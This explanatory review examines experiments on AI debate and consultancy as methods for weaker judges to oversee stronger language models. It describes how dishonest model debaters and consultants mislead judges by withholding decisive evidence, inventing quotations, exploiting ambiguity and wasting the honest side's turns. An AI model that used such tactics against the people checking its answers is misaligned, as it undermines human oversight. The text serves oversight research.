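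Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and critique, then played a tournament. Each faced four opponents of similar strength. Every pair debated the same 291 questions twice, swapping sides the second time so that neither benefited from having more of the easy answers. GPT-4-Turbo judged, and Khan and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, which were originally a way to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the first is

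1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1 without selection to 0. Across all the judge models they tried, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection had a rating of 141, which corresponds to winning about 69% of debates against Claude 2.1 without selection.

Each debater also received separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When two copies of the same debater meet, their general skill cancels out, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the advantage of being on the correct side. By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points.

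Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge's accuracy rose with the debater's overall rating. In consultancy, accuracy fell as selection made consultants more convincing, because those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so selection had more room to improve the deceptive arguments.

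Part of this contrast follows from how the two setups work. If consultants become persuasive enough on both sides, accuracy must fall to 50%. In a debate between equals, only one side can win, so accuracy stays the same if both sides' persuasiveness rises equally. The important empirical result is that the correct side gained more. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this when they proposed that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the rules of debate don't guarantee it.

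The best predictor of a debater's rating was its underlying language model. More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. The judge may therefore have done better because stronger models found better evidence. That would be good news for debate, but it would not show that persuasive skill leads to truth.

The result also depended on which model selected the arguments. It was clearest when GPT-4-Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates. When GPT-4-Base selected them, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as judge was lower and rose less consistently with the debaters' ratings. The upward trend does not require the same model in both roles, however, since accuracy also rose with debater strength when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged arguments that GPT-4-Turbo had selected.

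Evidence from human judges is more limited. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates in which a model argued against a copy of itself, using versions of two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5 (rated −60). Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the theory predicts, although the questions were different. But the two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite the 139-point gap between them. Their ratings came from model judges, so people and models are probably persuaded by different things, and a rating that predicts a model's verdict may not reliably predict a person's.

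### How far to trust a confident judge

Judges who make mistakes are more useful if their confident verdicts are usually right, because people can then set the doubtful ones aside. Michael and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right. The error was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies, where zero would be perfect. Even in debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

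The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment instead tended to be underconfident about debates. Excluding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. At every confidence threshold the researchers tried, the remaining debate verdicts were more accurate than the remaining consultancy verdicts.

Differences in procedure may explain why one group of judges was overconfident and the other underconfident. Khan and colleagues' judges could not report more than 95% confidence and had spent an hour or two on a calibration training game. Michael and colleagues' judges decided when to stop, and people are likely to stop when they feel sure, even if they have just been misled.

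Model judges were overconfident under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, even though it was more than 98% confident. A supervisor who kept only a model's confident verdicts would therefore get less protection than the human results suggest.

### Questions and extra rounds

Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were equally accurate whether they could comment between rounds or only read a finished debate. The researchers found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. The result suggests that judge questions were not responsible for the improvement since 2022. Letting model judges ask questions slightly lowered their accuracy.

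Debate evidently can work without questions from the judge, but this doesn't settle whether questions help when the debaters are people. In pilot trials, Michael and colleagues found that silent judges sometimes stayed confused about basic points. Human debaters may also answer questions better than the language models of 2023 did.

Longer debates did not help model judges either. In Khan and colleagues' debates of up to six rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge stayed about the same, GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round, and the best results came after one or two rounds. Similarly, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used trained debaters, reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. In consultancy, however, extra rounds helped Khan and colleagues' model judges, perhaps because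 asking more questions made them less likely to accept the consultant's claims.

Hiding the story is therefore the most plausible of the three explanations for the change since 2022. Khan and colleagues also got no benefit in early trials where the judge had the same material as the debaters, which fits this explanation. The evidence is indirect, however, because the tests of questions and extra rounds used model debaters, and the tests of extra rounds also used model judges. A direct test would show the same debates to judges with and without access to the story and give both groups unlimited time.

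### Limits the researchers set on their results

Both teams present their findings as evidence about one kind of expert advantage. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to larger gaps in knowledge, or to debaters who are better than the judge at reasoning or persuasion. Their judges began with no strong opinion about the answer. In a political or ethical dispute, a judge might begin with a firm view and discount good arguments against it.

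They also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked. Reading the transcripts can't rule this out, because someone would have to invent the better strategy and guess how the judge and the honest debater would have responded. On some questions, the best arguments from both sides may also be too complicated for the judge to follow. They hope that judges would at least report their uncertainty in such cases, but this requires judges to be well calibrated, and their own judges were not when they were highly confident.

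Khan and colleagues add that their debaters were commercial models whose training encouraged honesty, so the results may not apply to models that are trying to deceive. They also expect debate to need evidence that the judge can verify. In fields with no story to quote, that evidence might be an experiment or a simulation. A scientific question might also require a whole literature instead of one story of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

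Bowman wanted the next tests to use questions on which even careful judges with plenty of time and resources would have to rely on the debaters. Some of what a stronger model knows may not be written anywhere a judge could read. Khan and colleagues point out that such a model may use knowledge absorbed in training, which it could not easily cite and a quotation checker could not easily confirm.

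## How lacking a text differs from lacking ability

Researchers can tell an information gap from a capability gap by giving the judge all the information the debaters have and enough time to go through it. If the judge still does worse than the debaters, it was short of ability; if the difference disappears, it was short of information.

In hidden-text debates, most of the difference disappears once the judge can read the text. Khan and colleagues' strongest model judge was right about half the time without the story and 92.5% of the time with it. The remaining errors may also have little to do with ability, because Michael and colleagues found that some official answers to such questions are arguable or wrong. The test also has to account for reading time, since the judges in the 2022 experiments could open the whole story but had only minutes with it.

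ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of these puzzles and Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5%. Both models saw the same grids, so showing Flash more of the puzzle could not close this gap. When Flash judges Pro's solutions, it has to check an answer it can already see.

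Making a judge more capable does little to make up for a missing text. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) studied models that check other models' writing for errors, without any debate. On one benchmark, it tested three judge models, whose prices differ 10- to 17-fold, with and without the source documents. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

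In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. This was a mistake, because one passage gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, and no judge, however intelligent, could have found the mistake from the reply alone. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed to the one with the price range.

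### An excerpt or a step

Suppose x is the material a question is about and f(x) is the correct answer. In a hidden-text debate, the judge could work out f(x) from x but does not have x. The debaters show the judge an excerpt e, which settles the question if f has the same value for every text containing e that the judge considers possible.

With a capability gap, the judge has x but cannot work out f(x), or cannot do so with reasonable effort. An excerpt from x can direct the judge's attention, but it contains nothing the judge didn't already have. The debaters have to give a chain of steps from x to an answer. If the chain is too long or too difficult for the judge to check as a whole, they have to narrow their disagreement to a single step the judge can check.

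A decisive excerpt can be as short as one sentence, as in Khan and colleagues' debate about Tangier. The lines the debaters quoted fit both a story in which Paul studies meat and one in which he scouts for tourists. Neither debater quoted Paul's complaint about the tourist trade, which fits only the first story, as anyone who can read would see.

For a capability gap, consider a well-known false proof that 2 = 1:

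1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factor both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by a − b: a + b = b.
6. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

A judge who has forgotten most school algebra can read all six lines without finding the mistake, and reading them again may not help. An opponent only has to point out that line 5 divides by a − b, which is zero because of line 1. The judge can check this even without being able to find the mistake alone. The absurd conclusion here shows that something is wrong, but a judge of a new theorem would have no such warning.

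Irving and colleagues imagined the same situation with a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first error is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words mean, so the debaters continue until they disagree about one simple inference. For example, they may agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. The judge can see that this conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is.

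If the debaters could halve the disputed part of a proof each round, as in the prime-counting example, they would narrow 120,000 lines to one in about 17 rounds. But someone has to know where the error is, and some arguments have so many steps that neither debater can find it. The judge also has to evaluate the last step correctly. A hidden-text debate about a short story hardly tests either condition.

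### When a few excerpts are enough

Even a judge with perfect reasoning can fail if the debaters can't show enough of the text. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* models this mathematically as "feature debate", inspired by the early experiment with hidden images of digits. In this model, the world is a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. The debaters can't misreport features, because the opponent could expose the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for every possible world and updates them correctly on each revealed feature, except that the judge ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal.

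The honest debater wins if they can reveal every feature the answer depends on, but debate can fail badly if there is even one more feature than they can reveal. Suppose that the answer is yes only if 20 features are all present, that each has a 50% chance of being present, and that the debate lasts ten rounds. If all 20 are present, the honest debater can show only ten, and the liar will avoid showing the rest. The judge then thinks there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the other ten are present, and confidently but wrongly answers no.

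A liar can also waste the honest debater's turns. In another example from the same paper, the liar reveals a fact that seems to ruin the honest side's case, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing a second fact that cancels it. If there are enough such facts, the debate ends before the honest debater gets to the main evidence. To detect this kind of failure, the paper suggests checking whether the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in a different order. If it does, the debate is probably not finding the truth.

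Most questions in the hidden-story experiments are on the easy side of this limit, since few require a large part of the story. The positive results therefore come mainly from questions whose decisive evidence fits into a few quotations.

### What the quotations contribute

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw on average 3.5% of the story, which is about 970 characters, or roughly 170 words. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that, with only the most relevant 11% of a source, judges caught 98% as many of the real errors as they did with the full source. Those passages were the ones closest to the claims under review, and no debaters chose them.

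Since so little text can be enough, the debaters might be helping mainly by finding it. Khan and colleagues tested this with three versions of debate and consultancy, using GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The experts could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. In both protocols the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments lowered accuracy because it made experts defending the wrong answer more persuasive. Khan and colleagues still used both in their main experiments, since the combination is easier for people to read and closer to how they use language models.

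This result makes it harder to extend their findings to capability gaps. A judge who already has all the material gains little from quotations and must rely mostly on the debaters' arguments, which were less useful than quotations here. The only judge tested was a model from 2023, and people may get more out of an argument. But when Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through the project, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. Elasky and colleagues also point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence.

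Retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because Michael and colleagues' human consultants revealed more of the story than their debaters did, but the judges they advised were less accurate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to supply a lot of evidence because the judge has no other reason to believe them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it. This effect doesn't depend on hidden text, so it is the part of the result most likely to carry over to a judge who can read the whole story.

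Debate depends on the opponent's ability to prove a refutation. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. The honest debater could call it an invention, but the dishonest one could say the same about the real story. A judge who has all the material can catch an invented passage without software. The danger for that judge is an invalid step that looks valid.

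### Why judges got the answer wrong

Both teams read the transcripts of sessions in which the judge chose wrongly, then recorded the causes of each mistake. The table gives the percentage of these sessions in which each cause appeared. The human-expert columns come from Michael and colleagues, and the model-expert columns come from Khan and colleagues. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100.

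| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human experts, debate | Human experts, consultancy | Model experts, debate | Model experts, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct side chose or used evidence poorly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | Not applicable | 52 | Not applicable | 74 |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
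| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Correct side did not answer its opponent | 21 | 0 | 26 | Not applicable |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | Not recorded | Not recorded | 26 | 5 |
| Correct answer was only implicit in the story | 4 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | Not recorded | Not recorded | 2 | 4 |

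The most common problem under both protocols was that the judge never saw the decisive evidence. In debates, the correct side overlooked it or chose something weaker, and in consultancies, a dishonest expert withheld it. Khan and colleagues often found that the correct debater had not used a passage in the story that would have proved the right answer or disproved a false claim.

Judges rarely failed because the reasoning was too hard for them. With model experts, an invalid leap of logic contributed to only 2% of the wrong verdicts in debates, and a confusing exchange to 9%. Both shares would probably grow if the debaters could reason much better than the judge. More skilled debaters would probably miss fewer quotations, but their skill might not help a judge who can't follow the best argument.

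The percentages are rough because the teams defined their categories differently, and Michael and colleagues had only about 25 wrong verdicts for each protocol. The causes are also the researchers' own interpretations.

### Too much to read

The best defence of hiding text from judges is that supervisors of AI systems really will face more material than they can read. Someone judging a claim about a large program, a company's records or the scientific literature on a drug may be able to understand every page but not have time to read it all. Michael and colleagues found that their judges needed only a small share of the story, and they see this as promising for such cases.

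*Debate is efficient with your time* mathematically analyzes judges who can read only a small part of the material. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate transcript together, to reach the right answer whatever the dishonest debater does. The transcript can be extremely long, because only the bits the judge reads are counted.

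The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates could compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its inputs, or points to the final output if he accepts her working. The judge needs log₂ m bits to identify the gate Bob chose and three more to read its output and two inputs, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one gate must be wrong, and an honest Bob will name it. Bob can't find a wrong gate if all of them are right.

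No protocol can do much better, because a judge needs at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on all n bits of the input. The paper's main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This is a slightly larger version of PSPACE, the class that Irving and colleagues had used to describe what debate can do. For an input of a million bits, the paper gives a figure of around 20 queries. A harder problem, with a circuit of n³ gates, would need about 63 by the same method, which is still a tiny fraction of the input.

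Related theoretical work counts human judgments instead of bits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question, and looks for debates that solve many kinds of problem while consulting the oracle only a few times. This model takes the human's answers as given, so it describes a shortage of human time rather than poor human judgment.

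The theory supports the idea that a judge can decide correctly after reading very little, but it only partly supports hidden-text experiments. In cross-examination, the judge reads a step of Alice's working and checks that it follows, so the method helps both a judge who couldn't do the computation and one who couldn't read the input. In a hidden-text debate, the software confirms only that some words are in the story, and the judge has to decide what they prove. The theoretical results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper lists weaker debaters and tests with real language models as open problems.

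Supervisors will also often have both too much to read and too little ability to understand it. A supervisor who has no time to read a million lines of code may not understand the crucial function even after a debater points to it. Hidden-text experiments represent the search for that function well, but not the difficulty of understanding it, because a judge can nearly always understand a passage from a story after seeing it.

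### Knowledge that nobody can quote

The defence is weakest for knowledge that isn't in any document. Michael and colleagues are concerned about what they call inductive knowledge, meaning complex patterns or lessons drawn from a great many examples, such as expert intuition, practical know-how and knowledge of language. An English speaker knows that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" sounds wrong, but no single sentence proves it, because the evidence is spread thinly over thousands of sentences.

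Feature debate shows why this is a problem even for a judge who reasons perfectly. Each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an answer is right and the probability that it is wrong. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, or log-odds of zero. Forty facts support the true answer and add 0.2 each, while three facts support the false answer and subtract 1 each. A judge who saw all of them would end at 8 − 3 = 5, or 99.3% for the truth. In a three-round debate, each side reveals only its three strongest facts, so the judge ends at 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, or about 8%, even though every revealed fact is true.

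In a real debate, the honest debater could try to get around this by claiming that forty such facts exist and challenging the opponent to deny it. Feature debate leaves out general claims like this one, although the paper that introduced it describes them as critical to whether debate works. If the debate is about a story, the opponent could dispute the claim and the judge could ask to see more of the forty passages. But a language model that learned the pattern from its training data may not know which examples the pattern came from, and so couldn't produce them.

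Khan and colleagues call what a model retains in this way parametric knowledge, after the parameters, or weights, that store it. This knowledge also complicates the test of giving the judge everything the debaters have, because the obvious thing to hand over is the training data, and no person could read that much text. Even a judge who did read it might not notice the pattern. In that case the judge would lack both the information and the ability to learn from it, whereas hiding a short story from the judge reproduces only the lack of information.

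Some of this knowledge can be checked if it leads to a prediction. A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis may still be able to say what a scan will show. Michael and colleagues imagine debaters proposing experiments that the judge could run, which would serve the same purpose as verified quotations from a story. This only works for questions where a decisive experiment is practical, and debaters would still need to explain why its result favours one answer.

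As Beth Barnes had expected, stories pose a mild form of the same difficulty, because they can leave readers with an impression they cannot trace to particular words. The difference is that a judge could in principle read the story and form the same impression.

Researchers who want the gap to include reasoning and persuasion have to create it another way, usually by choosing a weaker judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, notes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact and describes simulating a realistic gap as the core difficulty for debate experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters and has people without expertise in the subject and eight other models as judges. One reason for this choice is that a difference in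 general capability includes skills such as persuasion, while privileged access to information is a single advantage. The paper acknowledges that this measure is also limited, because the size of the gap varies from judge to judge and a model's lower benchmark scores do not show which of the abilities needed for judging it lacks.

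## The first tests in which the judge saw everything

Before hiding any stories from the judge, Khan and colleagues spent a few weeks on debates in which the judge had all the material the debaters had. They describe these trials, nearly all of which failed, in an appendix to their paper.

### Trials before the hidden story

Most of the trials used GPT-4 in every role. Two copies argued for opposing answers to a question from a public benchmark, and a third judged. Khan and colleagues tested whether the model would answer more accurately after reading an argument between copies of itself. On nine of ten benchmarks, the judge was less accurate than GPT-4 answering directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out popular misconceptions.

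For each benchmark, Khan and colleagues compared debate with whichever direct method had worked best, which was a strict standard. GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, and they thought debate might help more on harder ones. They tried GPQA, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions that experts wrote so that a web search would be little help. GPT-4 scored below 40%, and its debaters seemed not to know enough science to make a persuasive case. With the same model in every role, it is difficult to find a question on which debate could help much, because the judge doesn't need the debaters if GPT-4 knows the answer, and the debaters have little to offer if it doesn't.

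One trial did include a capability gap. GPT-4 debated, and Claude 2, a weaker model, judged. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after a debate than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. They gave no accuracy figures for this trial.

Debaters often conceded on exam questions, but this doesn't explain the failure with Claude 2. A concession shows which answer the debater's model would give, and GPT-4's answers should have been more reliable than Claude 2's.

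After these trials, the researchers switched to stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge then had to rely on the debaters, so the researchers could use their best model as the judge. They found that a stronger judge also spread the debaters' ratings over a wider range, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the protocol had worked.

### The objection to the abstract

When the paper appeared, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that its abstract was overstated. The abstract claimed that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, without limiting the claim to one dataset on which the debaters knew more than the judge. The commenter also understood that debate had failed in other domains, and thought readers should read the paper as finding a case where debate works. The commenter thought a more natural test would use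 something like physics questions and a weaker judge, and would compare debate with that judge's own attempt.

Valentine, one of the paper's authors, accepted much of this and promised to revise the abstract. The later version limits the claim to QuALITY. He thought the early failures happened because a debate adds noise to a decision the judge would usually have got right alone. He didn't consider them strong evidence against debate, because the team had trained no models and had moved on after a few weeks. He also thought that supervising a stronger model doesn't require a model to be able to improve itself by debate.

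Valentine then described a test that could change his mind. Once a model clearly better than GPT-4 existed, he wanted to see it debate before a GPT-4 judge with nothing hidden, on tasks where the two models' scores were far apart. If GPT-4 did no better with the debate than alone, he would count that against debate. Researchers have since run tests of this kind with much stronger models.

### What the choice of task changes

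The early failures don't make the QuALITY result less reliable. Khan and colleagues adopted a design that Michael and colleagues had already used, and they had a reason to expect it to work, so they weren't trying datasets until one gave a positive result by luck. They also ran their main human experiment on questions the judges had not seen in earlier rounds.

The failures limit how far the result should be generalized. Debate helped only in the set-up that leaves the judge with almost no other information, though the main experiments alone could lead a reader to expect it to help most judges who know less than the debaters.

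When the team moved to hidden stories, however, the judge not only lost access to the text but was also a stronger model. Valentine pointed out that weak judges struggled even with hidden text, where debate helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and gave no clear benefit to GPT-3.5. Claude 2's failure on exam questions may therefore have had more to do with its weakness as a judge than with its access to the question. Separating the two explanations requires testing the same judges on both kinds of task.

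### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison at Google DeepMind for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. Each question had two answer choices.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the debaters have that a weaker judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
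| Hidden text ("extractive") | QuALITY; BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; a version of GPQA with an expert's explanation of each answer | The story, article or explanation, and greater ability |
| Nothing hidden ("closed") | MMLU; GPQA without the explanations; TruthfulQA; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles | Greater ability only |
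| Images ("multimodal") | MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures | Nothing, because only the debaters' own model could judge images |

For the mathematics problems, the judge chose between two short computer programs, only one of which produced the right result. For the logic puzzles, it chose between two chains of reasoning from stated rules. Kenton and colleagues made the wrong chain by negating statements in the right one, for example changing "is" to "is not".

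Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the experiment, played every debater and consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, a small open model; GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were roughly equal in ability; and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The debates followed Khan and colleagues' format, except that the debater model picked the most persuasive of four drafts of each argument.

Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on all nine tasks. The only doubt concerns the image questions, where the paper's main text calls the difference statistically significant and its appendix does not. Compared with the unaided judge, debate did much less well:

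| Judge | Hidden text: debate against the unaided judge | Nothing hidden: debate against the unaided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro judged, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

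Kenton and colleagues calculated these p-values with a paired permutation test. The test swaps the debate result and the unaided judge's result on a random set of questions, then recalculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

The two middle rows, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, matter most for scalable oversight. Kenton and colleagues consider Gemma too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro has no stronger model to learn from when nothing is hidden. They conclude that debate gave the two middle judges a small benefit or none. The benefit for GPT-3.5 is uncertain because they tested four judges on these tasks at the usual 5% threshold, and a strict correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

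This largely answers the question that the earlier trials left open. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were capable enough to benefit from debate when they couldn't see the text, but most of the benefit disappeared when they could see everything, with the same model debating. The two types of task used different questions, except for GPQA, which appears in both. Even the GPQA comparison isn't clean, because in one version the debaters have an explanation, hidden from the judge, of why the right answer is right, and in the other they have to work that out.

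### What the extra rounds and the full text added

On tasks with a text that could be hidden, all four judges, even Gemma, did best when they simply read the whole text instead of a debate about it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is best used directly, even by a weak model. This implies that a supervisor with time to read the relevant document should read it.

Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, whether or not the task had a hidden text. Khan and colleagues had found much the same on QuALITY, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that its questions can be settled in the opening statements, before the debaters reply to each other. If so, QuALITY hardly tests whether a judge benefits from seeing a debater expose an opponent's mistake, which is one of the main reasons to hold a debate. The tasks with nothing hidden should have tested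 this better, but the replies made no significant difference there either.

Other changes to the procedure also made little difference. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't significantly help, and choosing the best of four drafts didn't make debates noticeably more accurate. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that works through the problem alone pays less attention to the debaters, whose reasoning may be better.

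They say strong evidence for debate would be either a clear win over the unaided judge on every kind of task or accuracy matching the full-text judge's, and they found neither. They remain optimistic for two reasons. First, debate is meant as a training method, and they trained no debaters. Second, companies train language models mostly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task that the models would do better after a little training. They propose testing this by training judges on debates.

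### Judges who heard the right argument and missed it

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had chosen the wrong answer on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning, but the judge failed to act on it. In the twelfth, the honest debater had argued poorly.

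The other 12 debates were about TruthfulQA questions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. In one, the judge made a logical error, and in the last, the question could not be settled without outside information.

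Judges failed for almost opposite reasons in the logic puzzles and the hidden-story debates. Human judges of the hidden-story debates usually went wrong because they never saw the decisive quotation, and rarely because of faulty logic. In the logic puzzles, the decisive point was often on the page, but the judge couldn't use it. The size of this contrast is uncertain because the sample is small and the judges were of different kinds, but a contrast like this is expected if hiding a text mostly creates a shortage of evidence. Debaters who find better quotations would solve the problem in the hidden-story debates, but the logic puzzles require a better judge or arguments that a poor judge can follow.

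### Debater strength matters less when the judge can see

On QuALITY, Khan and colleagues had found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues looked for the same pattern on their tasks. Their five debaters were the four judge models and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that picked the best of four drafts. These debaters played 512 matches with only opening statements, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main judge.

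All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, stronger debaters also made the judge more accurate. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less with those ratings. The advantage of defending the correct answer also didn't clearly grow with debater strength on these tasks, although it had in Khan and colleagues' tournament. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what the debaters say when they can't read the text themselves. They describe the overall trend as weakly promising, and say that the stronger trend on QuALITY may not generalise well to other tasks.

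This weakens one of the most encouraging findings from the hidden-story experiments. If a judge improves because better debaters find better evidence, there is no reason to expect the same improvement when the judge already has the evidence. But the matches with only opening statements included no rebuttals, so they can't show whether stronger debaters are better at exposing each other's mistakes.

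### Letting the expert choose a side

In all these comparisons, consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that this makes it too easy for debate to beat consultancy, and proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Training rewards the consultant according to how convincing the judge finds its case. After training, the user accepts the answer the consultant picks.

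Roger argues that this can work even if the consultant could be trying to deceive people, because a consultant trained to be convincing will choose whichever answer is easier to defend. If the best case for the truth convinces the judge more than the best case for the falsehood, the consultant has to pick the truth to get the highest reward.

Roger also described situations in which open consultancy works better than debate. Suppose arguments for the correct answer are slightly more convincing on average, but each verdict also depends heavily on chance, such as the judge's reaction to a phrase. A debate compares one argument from each side, so chance decides most verdicts and accuracy stays close to 50%. A consultant who can't predict the judge's reactions does best by always arguing for the correct answer, because those arguments are more convincing on average. Roger gave a 70% probability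 that open consultancy, with a consultant trained by reinforcement learning, would beat debate on QuALITY.

Researchers who work on debate replied under the post. One, who had helped run the earlier experiments, explained that they assigned sides at random to measure how much a judge learns from each protocol, which is harder to see when the judge can score well just by deferring to the model. The same researcher thought a fair test would also let debaters choose their answers. In another reply, a researcher challenged the assumption that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol. A skilled writer can produce a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert who sees only one of them may accept it, whereas the judge in a debate sees both and has to choose.

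Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy without training the consultant. They kept the consultancies they had already run in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. The judge still made the final decision. They also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, defends the answer it would choose and its opponent defends the other. They reused their existing debates for this and recorded which side was the protagonist. The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images.

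In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to be convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges sided with the protagonist less often, so they were somewhat less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

As an invented example, suppose an expert answers 840 of 1,000 questions correctly. A judge who accepts 95% of the expert's answers, right or wrong, approves 798 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, so the judge's accuracy is 80.6%. Now suppose that, after hearing an opponent, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls slightly, to 79.4%, but the judge catches 80 of the expert's 160 mistakes instead of 8.

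The second judge is more useful for training because it rewards the expert far more often for correct answers than for mistakes. The first rewards both equally often, so training with it would reinforce whatever the expert already believes. But someone who only wants an answer would do better to ignore both judges and accept the expert's choice, which is right 84% of the time.

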